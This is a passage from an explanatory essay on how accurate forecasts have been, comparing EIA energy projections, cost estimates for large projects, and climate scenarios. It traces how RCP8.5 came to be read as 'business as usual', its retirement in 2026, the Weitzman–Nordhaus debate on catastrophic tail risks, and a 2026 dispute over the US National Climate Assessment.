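Kaack and colleagues tested a simple way to get a better range. A forecaster groups the errors of past projections by how many years ahead each projection was made, then calculates the standard deviation of each group. For a new ten-year projection, the forecaster draws a normal curve around the projected value, using the standard deviation of past ten-year errors.

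The EIA now publishes these standard deviations in its reviews. In 2022 the standard deviation for carbon dioxide emissions ten years ahead was 12.2%. If the agency projected 5 billion tonnes, there would be about a two-in-three chance of an outcome between 4.5 and 5.7 billion. Errors in prices are lopsided, so Kaack and colleagues used the logarithm of the ratio between the projected and actual price. On this scale, the standard deviation for oil prices ten years ahead was 0.81, which means multiplying and dividing the projection by about 2.2. A projected price of $80 a barrel would have a two-in-three range of roughly $36 to $180.

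An oil company might find that range too wide to be useful, but a narrower one would overstate how accurately anyone has forecast oil prices.

To test the method, Kaack and colleagues built ranges from projections and outcomes up to 2002 and applied them to later projections. They scored the ranges with the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score from single events to a range of possible values. The normal curve did significantly better than the agency's alternative projections for all 18 quantities. For 14 of them, it was also the best or second best of the four statistical methods they tried.

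One of the other methods reproduced the pattern of past errors exactly, including any tendency to be too high or too low, but it did worse than the plain normal curve for most quantities. Correcting the main projection for its typical past error improved the forecasts of coal production and household energy use, but almost no others. For example, the agency had underestimated electricity sales in the 1990s, so a correction based on those years would have raised later projections just as sales were levelling off.

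Flyvbjerg reports that cost overruns on very large projects have stayed high and constant over the 70 years for which comparable data exist. It is therefore reasonable to raise the cost estimate for a new railway based on past overruns, whereas a similar correction would have made most of the energy forecasts worse. Forecasters in both fields can use the spread of past errors to set the width of a range, but they should move its centre only if those errors have had a consistent direction.

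The test used only about 30 annual outlooks, and it could check forecasts made nine years ahead against just five outcomes. Errors also came in runs, as when coal price forecasts were too high for years and then too low for years. Kaack and colleagues treated the scores as independent when they tested for significance, so their results are probably less certain than they appear. A normal curve may also understate the chance of extreme errors.

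Using past forecast errors to estimate uncertainty still has an important advantage over imagining what could go wrong, because past errors include the effects of surprises that nobody thought to model. Climate scientists have no such errors to use for projections for 2100.

### What explains the difference?

Railway budgets and temperature projections differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show why their records differ. Researchers can learn more by comparing forecasts that the same people made about different things, or forecasts of the same thing by people with different incentives.

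The first kind of comparison suggests that physical constraints matter a great deal. The models that did well on global temperature did badly on Antarctic sea ice and the tropical Pacific. The modellers had similar incentives in each case and waited about as long for the outcomes, so neither incentives nor waiting time can explain the difference. But conservation of energy ties global temperature to forcing, while nothing as simple determines where the winds will blow. Similarly, the engineers of the Channel Tunnel could rely on the laws of mechanics to design it but not to estimate its cost.

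The energy record fits this explanation too. The EIA used one modelling system for everything, yet its projections of nuclear generation were off by only 4% on average, compared with 47% for the price of natural gas. Nuclear stations run steadily and take many years to build or replace, so the existing stations largely determine output for the next decade. Such a constraint can make forecasting easier even though it isn't a law of nature.

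Global temperature is also an average over the whole planet. Averaging cancels out local fluctuations but not errors that the parts share, so it may not explain the record of temperature projections without the physics. The EIA's projections of energy use in homes, businesses, industry and transport had average errors between 7.0% and 11.6%. If the four sectors were equal in size and their errors independent, the error in the total should have been about half that of a typical sector. It was 9.2%, the same as the average for the four, because the agency tended to overestimate all of them.

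In the electricity projections, by contrast, errors partly offset each other. The agency projected too much generation from coal 98% of the time and usually too little from gas, wind and solar. All these sources serve the same demand, so an overestimate for one tends to come with an underestimate for another. The errors for the four sources ranged from 20% to 49%, but the error for total electricity sales was only 7.4%.

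A delay or a labour shortage affects many items in a construction budget at once, so the errors in their estimated costs are correlated. If a budget has 100 items of equal cost, each with an error of 20%, the total should have an error of only 2% if the errors are independent, but about 11% if the correlation between them is 0.3. And if the engineers priced every item 15% too low, the total will be 15% too low however many items there are.

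Planners have thousands of finished projects to learn from, while climate scientists have one Earth. The number of similar past cases should therefore favor planners, so it can't explain the main contrast between the records. Flyvbjerg blames "uniqueness bias", planners' tendency to see their own project as unlike any other and therefore ignore the rest. Past cases do help forecasters who use them. Even the EIA's 30 or so outlooks were enough to produce better ranges than its own alternative projections.

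Quick feedback has a similar limit. It clearly helps weather forecasters, and managers of large projects get much less of it. Flyvbjerg notes that these managers are often replaced during a project, so the person who sees the final cost may not have worked on the estimate. But the early climate modellers did fairly well with almost no feedback, and the EIA missed the rise of shale gas despite checking its work repeatedly. Forecasters learn from feedback about processes that keep working the same way, so it may be more useful for setting the width of a range than for predicting a change that hasn't happened before.

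Incentives are the most plausible reason project costs usually exceed the forecast. Development banks' infrastructure estimates showed little of the optimism that researchers have found in national governments' infrastructure estimates. According to Flyvbjerg, very large projects give politicians something visible to open, engineers a chance to build something new, and companies and unions a lot of work. All of them benefit if a low estimate gets the project approved. The EIA has less reason to favour a particular number, and by law its forecasts don't need any other government official's approval.

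A steady bias does not prove a motive, however. The EIA's assumption of unchanged laws helped make its projections of coal generation too high almost every time, although the agency gained nothing from it. Energy models overestimated the future cost of solar power for years, whereas a promoter of solar power would want low estimates. Flyvbjerg and colleagues report that some forecasters in Australia and the United States have faced lawsuits over misleading transport forecasts. If estimates become more accurate where such lawsuits are a real threat, that will be better evidence that incentives biased the earlier ones.

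People can also react to forecasts of their behaviour. A projection does not change how the atmosphere responds to emissions, but it may lead governments to cut them, and contractors may spend a generous budget because it is available. A warning can therefore prove inaccurate because people acted on it. It is hard to tell how often this happens, because governments have many reasons for what they do. For instance, they restricted halocarbons to protect the ozone layer, which made Hansen's projected warming too high.

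Government decisions can greatly change the outcome. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) projects that electric vehicles will make up about 40 to 46% of American cars and light trucks in 2050 if the vehicle standards adopted in 2024 remain, but only about 18% if they don't. A better model of the car market could refine each figure, but a forecaster would have to predict politics to choose between them. The agency has also renamed its Reference case the "Counterfactual Baseline", and warns that it "should not be regarded as the most likely of the cases".

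Managers' control over a project doesn't necessarily make its cost easier to forecast, because they can add stations as well as leave them out to stay within budget. Flyvbjerg lists large changes in scope as typical of very large projects, along with early commitment to one design, which makes it harder to stop or switch when costs rise. He also cites a finding that each extra year of construction is associated with about 4.6 percentage points more cost overrun. That doesn't show that delay causes the overrun, since a badly run project is likely to be both late and expensive.

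Managers' control over a project can also make its forecast look better than it was. A railway that opens on budget with half its stations counts as a success if researchers look only at cost. The record of solar farms suggests that the freedom to keep changing the design is more of a problem than control itself, because their managers have plenty of control but mostly install standard panels. The evidence on this point is weaker than the evidence on incentives, since the main transport averages don't separate changes in scope from other causes of cost growth.

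Physical constraints seem to best explain which quantities forecasters can get roughly right, and incentives seem to best explain why budget errors mostly go one way. Frequent testing helps most with calibration. The table rates six kinds of forecast on these three factors, using rough judgements rather than measurements.

| Forecast | Physical constraint | How often outcomes test it | Incentives |
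|---|---|---|---|
| Load that a standard beam will carry | Strong | Constantly, in laboratories and in use | Strongly favour caution, because failure can kill people |
| Chance of rain tomorrow | Strong for a day or two | Daily | Mostly favour accuracy |
| Global temperature in 30 years, for given emissions | Strong | Once in several decades | Mixed, with some pressure towards both drama and restraint |
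| Rainfall in one region in 30 years, for given emissions | Weak | Once in several decades | Mixed, as for global temperature |
| National energy use and emissions in 10 to 20 years | Moderate at first, because equipment lasts for years, then weak | Every year, but for projections made long before | Little to gain from a high or low number |
| Cost of a large railway | Weak, with a minimum cost but no maximum | Once per project, often after a decade or more | Favour a low number until the project is approved |

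## How did a very high emissions scenario come to be read as the expected future?

Nobody can forecast a century of emissions accurately, so climate scientists run their models on a small set of scenarios. From 2011 the highest of these was RCP8.5, in which radiative forcing reaches 8.5 watts per square metre by 2100. Researchers selected it as a high case, but within a few years hundreds of papers were calling it "business as usual", and many readers took it as the expected future.

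### A scenario near the top of the range

In 2007 the IPCC asked for new scenarios but left the work to the research community. *The representative concentration pathways* (van Vuuren, Edmonds and colleagues, 2011) reports that modellers reviewed 324 published scenarios, found 37 that met their criteria and picked four to update. They called these representative concentration pathways, or RCPs, and named each after its forcing in 2100: 2.6, 4.5, 6 and 8.5 watts per square metre. The four had to span the published range and lie far enough apart for climate models to give clearly different results. The modellers also wanted an even number, so that no scenario would look like the middle one.

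RCP8.5 was near the 90th percentile of "baseline" scenarios, which include no policy to limit climate change. About 40 published scenarios had similar forcing, but in most baselines emissions at the end of the century were close to those in RCP6. The 2011 paper warned readers not to interpret the RCPs as forecasts, and attached "no likelihood or preference" to any of them.

Readers could tell from the scenario's place at the 90th percentile that roughly nine in ten no-policy scenarios had less forcing. This doesn't mean there was a 10% chance of forcing that high, because modellers write scenarios to explore questions, and the spread of scenarios, like the spread of climate models, isn't a probability distribution.

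In *RCP 8.5*, Riahi, Rao and colleagues (2011) describe producing the scenario with a model that finds the cheapest way to meet the world's energy demand. They assumed 12 billion people by 2100, slow income growth and slow technological progress. In the scenario, the energy needed for each dollar of output fell by only 0.5% a year, half the historical rate. After a century, each dollar would still need 61% of the original energy, compared with 37% at the historical rate. Total energy demand nearly tripled.

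The model met most of that demand with fossil fuels because the alternatives stayed expensive. Renewable energy became less than 10% cheaper with each doubling of capacity, so ten doublings would leave its cost at 35% or more of the starting level. Coal use rose almost tenfold by 2100, partly to make liquid fuels as conventional oil ran short, and greenhouse gas emissions tripled. (Later accounts give smaller multiples for coal, such as 6.5, at least partly because they start from a year when the world was already burning more of it.)

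In *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario* (Hausfather, 2019), Detlef van Vuuren, who led the 2011 overview, explained why such high emissions are difficult to reach. They require several conditions at once, such as rapid population growth and heavy use of coal. Many more combinations lead to 6 or 7 watts per square metre, because a high value for one driver can offset a low value for another. A scenario whose assumptions all push in the same direction is therefore less likely than it may seem from any one of them.

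### How it became "business as usual"

Keywan Riahi and colleagues, who developed RCP8.5, described it as "a high-emission business as usual scenario", meaning that it lay at the high end of the range of no-policy scenarios. Other researchers kept "business as usual" but dropped "high-emission". Riahi later told Hausfather that he wished he had been clearer.

Careless wording alone probably wouldn't have led people to read RCP8.5 as the expected future if researchers had had another no-policy scenario. Of the four RCPs, only RCP8.5 came from a model run without climate policy, so anyone comparing a world with climate policy to one without it would naturally choose RCP8.5 for the second. The RCPs' planners had said in 2010 that this comparison was invalid, because the four scenarios came from different models with different assumptions about population and growth. They planned a fuller set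 with several no-policy baselines, but it arrived in 2017, about five years late.

Emissions trends at the time also made the label look reasonable. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) note in *Factcheck* that global carbon dioxide emissions had risen by 30%, and coal use by nearly 50%, in the decade before 2011. Until the early 2010s, actual emissions roughly followed RCP8.5.

"Business as usual" is also ambiguous. Riahi and colleagues used it to mean a world with no climate policy. *Should the RCP 8.5 Emissions Scenario Represent "Business as Usual"?* (2021), a review of the debate by the Canadian research centre PCIC, used it to mean a world that keeps its current policies and adds little to them. These meanings were close when few countries had climate policies, but they diverged as governments adopted more. In everyday speech, the phrase means what will probably happen.

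Hausfather's 2019 article says that "hundreds" of papers called RCP8.5 business as usual after the IPCC's 2013 report. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American advocacy group that opposes climate regulation, gives a much larger figure in *RCP8.5*, which says that the scenario and its successor underpinned "tens of thousands" of studies. The first figure refers to papers that used the label, and the second to papers that used the scenarios. Using the scenarios is not a mistake in itself, because strong forcing makes the effect of greenhouse gases easier to separate from internal variability, and running a similar scenario in each generation lets researchers compare new models with old ones.

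In Inside Climate News' *Worst Case Climate Scenario Might Be (Slightly) Less Dire Than Thought*, Hausfather says that scientists and policy experts had simplified an "unlikely high-risk future" into business as usual, and that the media amplified the message. The IPCC's 2013 report gave a best estimate of 4.3°C of warming by 2081–2100 under RCP8.5, and a reader who didn't notice that the estimate applied only to that scenario would have taken it as the forecast.

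Some people noticed this misreading early. Writing on the climate scientist Judith Curry's blog, Kummer (2015) accepted RCP8.5 as a worst case essential to cautious planning, but complained that scientists often inaccurately described it as what would happen without policy action.

### The dispute over coal and emissions

The first detailed challenge concerned the amount of coal in the ground. Energy modellers had long relied on the ratio of coal reserves to annual production, which was 300 years or more in the 1990s. *The 1,000 GtC Coal Question* (Ritchie and Dowlatabadi, 2016) describes how such figures led modellers to treat coal as a virtually unlimited backup supply that would replace oil and gas.

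A ratio of 300 means that reserves would last 300 years at the present rate of production. If production grew steadily to ten times its present level over a century, it would use up about 390 years' worth of coal at the present rate. Even the reserves implied by the generous old ratio would therefore not have been enough for a tenfold rise, unless miners could also extract coal not yet counted as reserves.

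Ritchie and Dowlatabadi (2017), in *Why do climate change scenarios return to coal*, argued that people probably could not mine as much coal as RCP8.5, the very high emissions scenario, assumed. The modellers had counted all the coal that geologists had identified, not just the fraction that people might be able to dig out, according to BloombergQuint's *Misleading Coal Estimates May Have Skewed Climate Projections* (2017). Ritchie and Dowlatabadi concluded that RCP8.5 was "exceptionally unlikely" and should not be a benchmark for policy studies. They were concerned that high baselines had shaped official figures such as the social cost of carbon, an estimate of the damage done by each extra tonne of carbon dioxide.

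The coal argument is strong evidence against RCP8.5, but it can't prove the scenario impossible, because higher prices and better technology can turn unusable deposits into reserves. Riahi and colleagues had openly assumed that people would extract fossil fuels "well beyond presently extractable reserves".

Hausfather and Glen Peters, an emissions researcher based in Norway, took the criticism to a wider audience in *Emissions* (2020). They asked scientists to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. They argued that the worst case was becoming less plausible each year as clean energy got cheaper and coal use levelled off. Hausfather also worried that an exaggerated baseline made cutting emissions seem harder than it was, and could lead to defeatism.

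On the day the article appeared, Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, pointed out that a Wall Street Journal opinion piece dismissing the need for rapid cuts had relied heavily on a similar article by Hausfather. Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the term "business as usual" but didn't think the change was very substantive. Mann's worry about how people might use the argument gives no reason to think that coal use will grow several-fold.

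Later that year, Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the scenario. *'Worst-case' CO2 emissions scenario is best for assessing climate risk and impacts* (2020) quotes their conclusion that "if RCP8.5 did not exist, we'd have to create it". They found that the world's total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 closely matched RCP8.5, and that emissions under current policies would stay close to it until mid-century. The pandemic would reduce the total by less than 1%.

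Cumulative emissions are the right quantity to check because they largely determine how much carbon dioxide warms the planet. But the check covered less than 10% of the emissions in RCP8.5. The world emits about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, so fifteen years add up to at most about 600 billion tonnes, compared with about 7,300 billion tonnes over the century in RCP8.5. A cumulative total is also slow to reflect changes in annual emissions. According to McSweeney and colleagues, emissions over the past decade have followed RCP4.5 more closely than RCP8.5.

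Schwalm and colleagues defended the use of RCP8.5 in studies of the period up to 2050, where their case is stronger because the scenarios have had less time to diverge. Using RCP8.5 in a study of flood risk in 2045 would not introduce a large error. It doesn't follow that the scenario was a reasonable guide to the end of the century.

Another defence is that the climate itself could add to the forcing, for example if thawing tundra released methane. When researchers ran climate models with RCP8.5's emissions and had the models calculate the concentrations, carbon dioxide was 44 parts per million higher on average and forcing was 0.25 watts per square metre higher. Under the proportional rule with a TCR of 1.8°C, that would add about 0.1°C. These models probably left out some feedbacks, but effects of this size would not turn a medium emissions path into RCP8.5.

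*How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality* (Pielke and Ritchie, 2021) blamed the scenario's long life on "a failure of self-correction in science." SSP5-8.5, which replaced RCP8.5 in 2017, gives this view some support because it was more extreme in some ways. Its carbon dioxide emissions at the end of the century were about 20% higher. Its modellers reached the same forcing by assuming a small, rich population instead of a large, poor one. Only one of the five sets of social and economic assumptions they tried could produce emissions that high.

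The production schedule explains some of the delay, however. Modellers renew the common scenarios only once in each cycle of climate modelling, and in the last cycle it took about five years to turn emissions data into finished climate runs. Scientists who wanted results from many models in 2021 had to use scenarios designed around 2015. This doesn't excuse the label, since authors could have changed their wording at any time.

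### The 2026 scenarios

In April 2026 the group that designs the shared scenarios for climate models retired SSP5-8.5, the old highest-emissions scenario. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues write in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (2026) that its emissions "have become implausible" because of the falling cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends.

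They count a scenario as plausible if it has a "non-negligible likelihood of occurring", and acknowledge that this is a subjective judgement. That judgement also depends on deliberately simplifying the scenarios by leaving out any damage that climate change does to economies, so that researchers who study the damage don't count it twice. This matters most for the highest scenario, because a badly damaged economy might not be able to produce such high emissions.

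In the new High scenario, governments abandon climate policies, the cost of renewable energy falls more slowly, and emissions are "as high as plausible". Van Vuuren and colleagues say this is clearly not business as usual. People would still have to burn considerably more fossil fuel than today's known reserves contain, though less than estimates of total resources, so a milder form of the coal objection applies to this scenario too.

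The Medium scenario assumes that climate policies stay as they were in 2025 and leaves out promises that governments have not backed with action. Van Vuuren and colleagues warn against treating it as "most likely". They decline to give a probability for any of the seven scenarios, and add that the real future might fall outside the set.

Hausfather ran the old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model, so the differences in the table come from emissions, not from changes in the science of warming. The ranges span the 5th to 95th percentiles.

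| Scenario | CO₂ emitted 2024–2100, billion tonnes | Warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 (old) | about 7,600 | 4.7°C (3.5–6.2) |
| SSP3-7.0 (old) | 5,140 | 3.7°C |
| High | 3,820 | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |
| Medium | 2,814 | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9) |
| High-to-low | 2,566 | 2.8°C (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium-to-low | 1,757 | 2.3°C (1.7–3.3) |
| Low | 673 | 1.8°C (1.3–2.7) |
| Low-to-negative | 384 | 1.7°C (1.2–2.5) |
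| Very low | 310 | 1.6°C (1.1–2.5) |

The highest scenarios in the three previous generations all gave between 4.6 and 4.9°C, so the fall to 3.3°C is the first large change in about twenty-five years. But the upper end of the range for High is 4.4°C, close to the old central estimate, because the climate may be more sensitive than expected. Temperatures also keep rising after 2100, and Hausfather puts the chance of passing 4°C by 2150 at about 60% under High and 25% under Medium.

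### What did the retirement show?

On 16 May 2026 President Trump posted that the United Nations' "TOP Climate Committee" had just admitted that its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!". McSweeney and colleagues reply that the IPCC made no such admission and neither develops nor owns the scenarios. A separate body, the World Climate Research Programme, coordinates their development. Some news coverage, including a Fox News report, also linked the scenario's development to the IPCC.

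The IPCC's denial is accurate for the new scenarios, which it only commented on. It was more involved in the original set, which included RCP8.5. The IPCC requested that set, and the modellers settled on the four forcing levels after discussions at one of its expert meetings.

Trump's larger mistake was to treat a projection as a forecast. Even if RCP8.5's emissions are implausible, the models may be right about the warming those emissions would cause. An executive order that Trump issued a year earlier was more accurate. It described RCP8.5 as a worst case based on "highly unlikely assumptions" and noted that scientists had warned against presenting it as a likely outcome.

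Researchers also disagree about how much of the change reflects real progress. In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster accept that RCP8.5 was never the right starting point for measuring that progress. They instead used the average of the no-policy scenarios in an IPCC database, which gives about 3.5°C of warming in 2100. The provisional version of the Medium scenario gave 2.8°C, so they attributed about 0.7°C of the 1.7°C gap between RCP8.5 and Medium to progress in policy and technology. The other 1.0°C isn't progress, because it is the difference between a high baseline and an average one. With the September figures of 4.7°C for RCP8.5 and 2.9°C for Medium, the same method gives about 0.6°C of progress out of a 1.8°C gap.

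In *No, RCP8.5 Did Not Become Implausible Because of Climate Policy*, Pielke argues that RCP8.5 was implausible from the beginning. He says the designers chose the forcing levels first and left modellers to find assumptions that would reach them, which for RCP8.5 meant burning about eight times as much coal. He has the order partly wrong, because the modellers adapted RCP8.5 from a scenario that Riahi and colleagues had published in 2007. But he is right that the wish for a very high forcing level helped to determine which scenario they picked. His criticism fits SSP5-8.5 better, since its modellers had trouble reaching a level inherited from the earlier set of scenarios.

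Chris Smith, a co-author of the 2026 paper, told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 "wasn't an implausible future" in 2010, and that the world has since made it implausible by slowing the growth of emissions. The growth in coal use before 2010 gives his view some support. It had averaged about 4% a year for a decade, faster than the 2.3% a year needed for a tenfold rise over a century. But the rise would have had to continue for another nine decades, and Ritchie and Dowlatabadi's work suggests that miners would have struggled to keep up.

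The two sides are now fairly close on how plausible a tripling of emissions was. Hausfather and colleagues concede that it "may never have been particularly plausible", though they think a doubling was possible. Their estimate of 0.7°C of progress doesn't depend on RCP8.5, so it could be right even if Pielke is entirely right about that scenario.

This estimate of progress depends on whether the average no-policy scenario was sound, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the progress. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi argued that exaggerated coal supplies had distorted the whole range of scenarios, not only the highest ones. If so, the true baseline was below 3.5°C and progress has been smaller than estimated. But the database dates from 2022 and already includes some of the fall in clean-energy costs, which would make the estimate too low. Climate Action Tracker, a group that assesses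 governments' policies, estimated 3.6°C under existing policies in 2015 and 2.6°C in 2026. This second estimate is useful, but it may share some of the same assumptions about coal.

Pielke's title also separates policy too sharply from other causes. Solar power became far cheaper than energy modellers had projected, partly because Germany and Japan subsidised it and China invested heavily in manufacturing. Some of those policies aimed at energy security or industrial growth. The share of the fall in projected emissions that resulted from climate policy therefore depends on which subsidies one counts as climate policy.

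### Would probabilities have prevented the misreading?

Van Vuuren and colleagues withhold probabilities because, they note, the probabilistic emissions forecasts that researchers have recently produced require subjective choices on which the field does not agree. The main uncertainty is also about what governments will decide, and past data may be a poor guide to that.

Estimates available in 2019 differed widely. Hausfather reported a survey in which energy experts gave RCP8.5 a 5% chance among possible no-policy futures. He also cited a study, co-written by the economist William Nordhaus, that put the chance of exceeding RCP8.5 by the end of the century at 35%. The two figures answer slightly different questions, but a sevenfold difference is a good reason to be reluctant to publish a single number.

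Yet either number, or a range as vague as "between 5 and 35%", would have corrected this mistake. Even with a 35% chance of reaching RCP8.5, emissions would probably stay below it, so nobody could have called it the expected future.

The lack of probabilities can't fully explain the mistake, because none of the four RCPs had a probability and people mistook only RCP8.5 for the expected future. RCP8.5 was also the only no-policy run, and it was described as "business as usual". Readers might have overlooked a probability anyway. The 2011 overview gave the 90th percentile and said that the scenarios were not forecasts, but hundreds of papers still treated RCP8.5 as the expected future. Peters told Hausfather in 2019 that only "a vanishingly small number of modellers" understood the background to the scenarios. Withholding probabilities seems to have done less to cause the mistake than to leave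 it uncorrected.

The 2026 paper does refer to probability when it defines an implausible scenario as one with negligible likelihood. Van Vuuren and colleagues also expect people to judge the High and Very low scenarios less likely than those in between. But without numbers, one reader may take "negligible" to mean one in a thousand and another one in twenty. Smith and Pielke may disagree about 2010 partly for this reason, since people have different standards for whether a 5% chance is plausible.

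Medium is probably the next scenario at risk of being misread. Its name suggests that it is in the middle, but it is the second warmest of the seven scenarios in 2100. Its rank doesn't show how likely it is either, because the designers included several low scenarios to study the goals of the Paris Agreement. Hausfather sees no reason to expect current policies to stay the same, but acknowledges that it may be tempting to treat them as a forecast. Medium's range of 2.2 to 3.9°C adds to the temptation because it looks like a 90% forecast of the temperature in 2100, but it leaves out all the uncertainty about emissions.

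## When does a worst case inform, and when does it mislead?

Some people mistook RCP8.5 for the expected future, but planners who reacted by ignoring bad outcomes could make a costlier mistake. Suppose minor floods cost a town £5 million in a typical year, and each year there is also a 1% chance of a flood that would cost £2 billion. The large flood adds £20 million a year to the average loss, four times as much as the minor ones, even though the town would probably go thirty years without one.

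### When the tail dominates the average

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman took this reasoning much further in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He argued that the small chance of catastrophe could matter more to climate policy than either the likely amount of warming or the rate at which economists discount the future.

Economists usually assume that extra consumption is worth more to people the poorer they are. In Weitzman's formula, the value of an extra unit is C^(−η), where C is consumption and η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, halving everyone's consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable, and quartering it makes an extra unit sixteen times as valuable. Weitzman asked how much people today should give up to guarantee one more unit in about two centuries. The answer is an average over possible futures, each weighted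 by its probability times the value of an extra unit there.

The table works out that product for two invented sets of odds. In both, the odds are relative to those of a single halving.

| Number of halvings (n) | Value of an extra unit | Product if the odds fall tenfold each time | Product if the odds fall as 1/n⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 16 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
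| 4 | 256 | 0.26 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 0.04 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 0.001 | 105 |

With the first set of odds, an analyst can stop after a few halvings without missing much. With the second, which has a fat tail, the products shrink at first and then grow without limit, so an analyst who stopped after three halvings would wrongly conclude that the worse cases hardly mattered.

Weitzman expects a fat tail because nobody knows how widely the possible outcomes are spread, so people have to estimate the spread from limited evidence. Even if the growth of consumption follows a normal curve, averaging over the curve's possible widths produces a distribution with a much fatter tail. Its odds fall only as a power of the distance from the centre, while the value of an extra unit of consumption rises exponentially as outcomes get worse. With any finite amount of evidence, the exponential rise eventually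 outweighs the falling odds, and the average value of an extra unit is infinite. Economists call this result the dismal theorem.

Taken literally, Weitzman's dismal theorem would mean that people should give up almost everything today for a slightly better future. Weitzman avoided this conclusion by limiting the loss, putting a very large but finite value on preventing the end of civilisation. How much people should give up then depends heavily on that value and on how far into the tail of the distribution the analyst looks.

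Weitzman also made a rough estimate of the tail. He averaged 22 studies to get a 5% chance of a climate sensitivity above 7°C, then allowed for greenhouse gases that warming might release from thawing soils. In the standard formula, sensitivity is 1.2 / (1 − g), where g is the strength of the feedbacks, so 7°C corresponds to a g of about 0.83. Adding 0.067 for the extra gases raises the result to 11.5°C. The same addition raises a sensitivity of 10°C to 22.6°C, because a change in g has a larger effect as g approaches 1. He rounded these results down to a 5% chance of more than 10°C of eventual warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, and called them "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

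Later evidence has made Weitzman's estimates look too high. The IPCC's 2021 assessment gives about a 5% chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 5°C. Weitzman's own adjustment would raise that threshold to 6.9°C, which would still be catastrophic but is far below his 11.5°C.

### Nordhaus's objection

William Nordhaus accepted that extreme events can matter greatly but thought Weitzman's theorem needed very strong assumptions, including that losing all consumption is infinitely bad. Suppose an asteroid might hit the Earth and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. Nordhaus (2010) points out in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* that, under Weitzman's formula, the world should pay however small the chance of a collision. In practice, societies accept tiny risks of disaster when removing them is ruinously expensive.

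The tail also has to be fat enough. In a simplified version of the theorem, Nordhaus let the odds of a collapse in consumption follow a power law with exponent k, where a smaller k means a fatter tail. The average value of an extra unit of consumption is then finite as long as η is less than k + 1. He estimated k at about 2.3 to 4.5 from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, including those due to civil wars and revolutions. With a k of 3, the average is infinite only if η is at least 4, and economists seldom assume that people are so averse to risk.

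That record is a weak guide to a global disaster, because a collapsing country can still trade with countries that aren't. Nordhaus argued more directly from ice cores, which he used to put an upper limit of about 12°C on climate sensitivity. If damage is limited too, any firm limit on warming rules out an infinite average loss. Weitzman had anticipated this reply, arguing that even if physics limits the warming, people know so little about the damage at high temperatures that the possible loss is unlimited for practical purposes.

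Nordhaus also found a mistake in how Weitzman combined the 22 studies. Combining two studies that use independent evidence should usually narrow the range, so the average of their 95th percentiles overstates the 95th percentile of the combined evidence. Nordhaus is right, but the studies share enough data and physics that treating them as fully independent would make the range too narrow.

The theorem leaves out policy. His most useful point for planners is that if no available policy could prevent the very worst outcomes, they shouldn't affect the choice between policies, however much they add to the expected loss. An extreme case should change a decision only if some option would do better than the others when it happens.

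The theorem's infinite result therefore looks fragile, but Weitzman's broader warning does not depend on it. Nordhaus describes a milder case where the best policy depends heavily on rare events but settles as the analyst includes rarer ones. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the particular mathematics. Computer and nuclear projects also have fat-tailed overruns, but governments can cancel those projects, an option they don't have with climate change.

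### Are catastrophes neglected?

The climate scientist Rowan Sutton made a similar case without the theorem in *ESD Ideas* (2018). He argued that the IPCC's assessments of physical science concentrated on what was likely, but decision-makers need to know about risk, which also depends on how much harm an outcome would do. Impacts generally grow with warming, so the level of warming that contributes most to the risk can be well above the most likely level. He wanted the IPCC to assess unlikely, high-impact outcomes that are physically plausible.

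The IPCC's next report did include such outcomes. For example, it said that a sea-level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 could not be ruled out under very high emissions, because scientists understand some ice-sheet processes poorly. A city can use that figure even though the IPCC had low confidence in it and gave it no probability.

In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues argued that researchers had neglected how climate change could lead to mass deaths, the collapse of societies or human extinction. They particularly wanted to study chains of events, such as a failed harvest that leads to war, which studies of one hazard at a time would miss. They proposed a research programme on these questions and a special IPCC report on catastrophic climate change.

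In their reply, *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (2022), Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie denied that researchers had neglected extreme futures, arguing that many studies had used implausibly high emissions scenarios such as RCP8.5.

Both groups could be right, because a field can have too many studies of extreme emissions and too few of catastrophe. A study of crop yields under RCP8.5 assumes extreme emissions but may not examine any consequences beyond the harvest. Kemp and colleagues wanted more research on what might happen after that, and some of that research could assume moderate emissions and an unusually sensitive climate.

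### The dispute over the US National Climate Assessment

In August 2026 the American government had to decide what to do with results from a climate scenario whose designers had retired it. The US Global Change Research Program, which coordinates federal climate research, must produce a national assessment every four years. On 25 August it proposed an amendment to the fifth assessment, published in 2023, covering results from RCP8.5, SSP5-8.5 and an older high-emissions scenario called A2. Climate.us' *Climate experts respond to the government's plan* (2026) lists all three.

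The proposal mainly restricts the use of those results, though people have described it as removing them. It would add caveats calling the projections implausible. *Trump Administration Proposes Changes To Biden-Era Climate Report* (Frazin, 2026) reports that the notice says the scenarios are not "plausible policy-relevant baseline futures" and tells federal agencies not to treat them as expected, likely, central or "policy-relevant".

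The programme's director, Matthew Wielicki, explained the reasoning to the Daily Wire, a conservative news site. In Olohan's *White House Ditches Outdated Climate Nightmares For Real-World Policy*, he says scientists had used high-emissions scenarios to stress-test climate models, but people later commonly read them as "business as usual". He adds that many of the assessment's statements about impacts rely on these scenarios, and that policymakers who respond to an implausible scenario make bad decisions.

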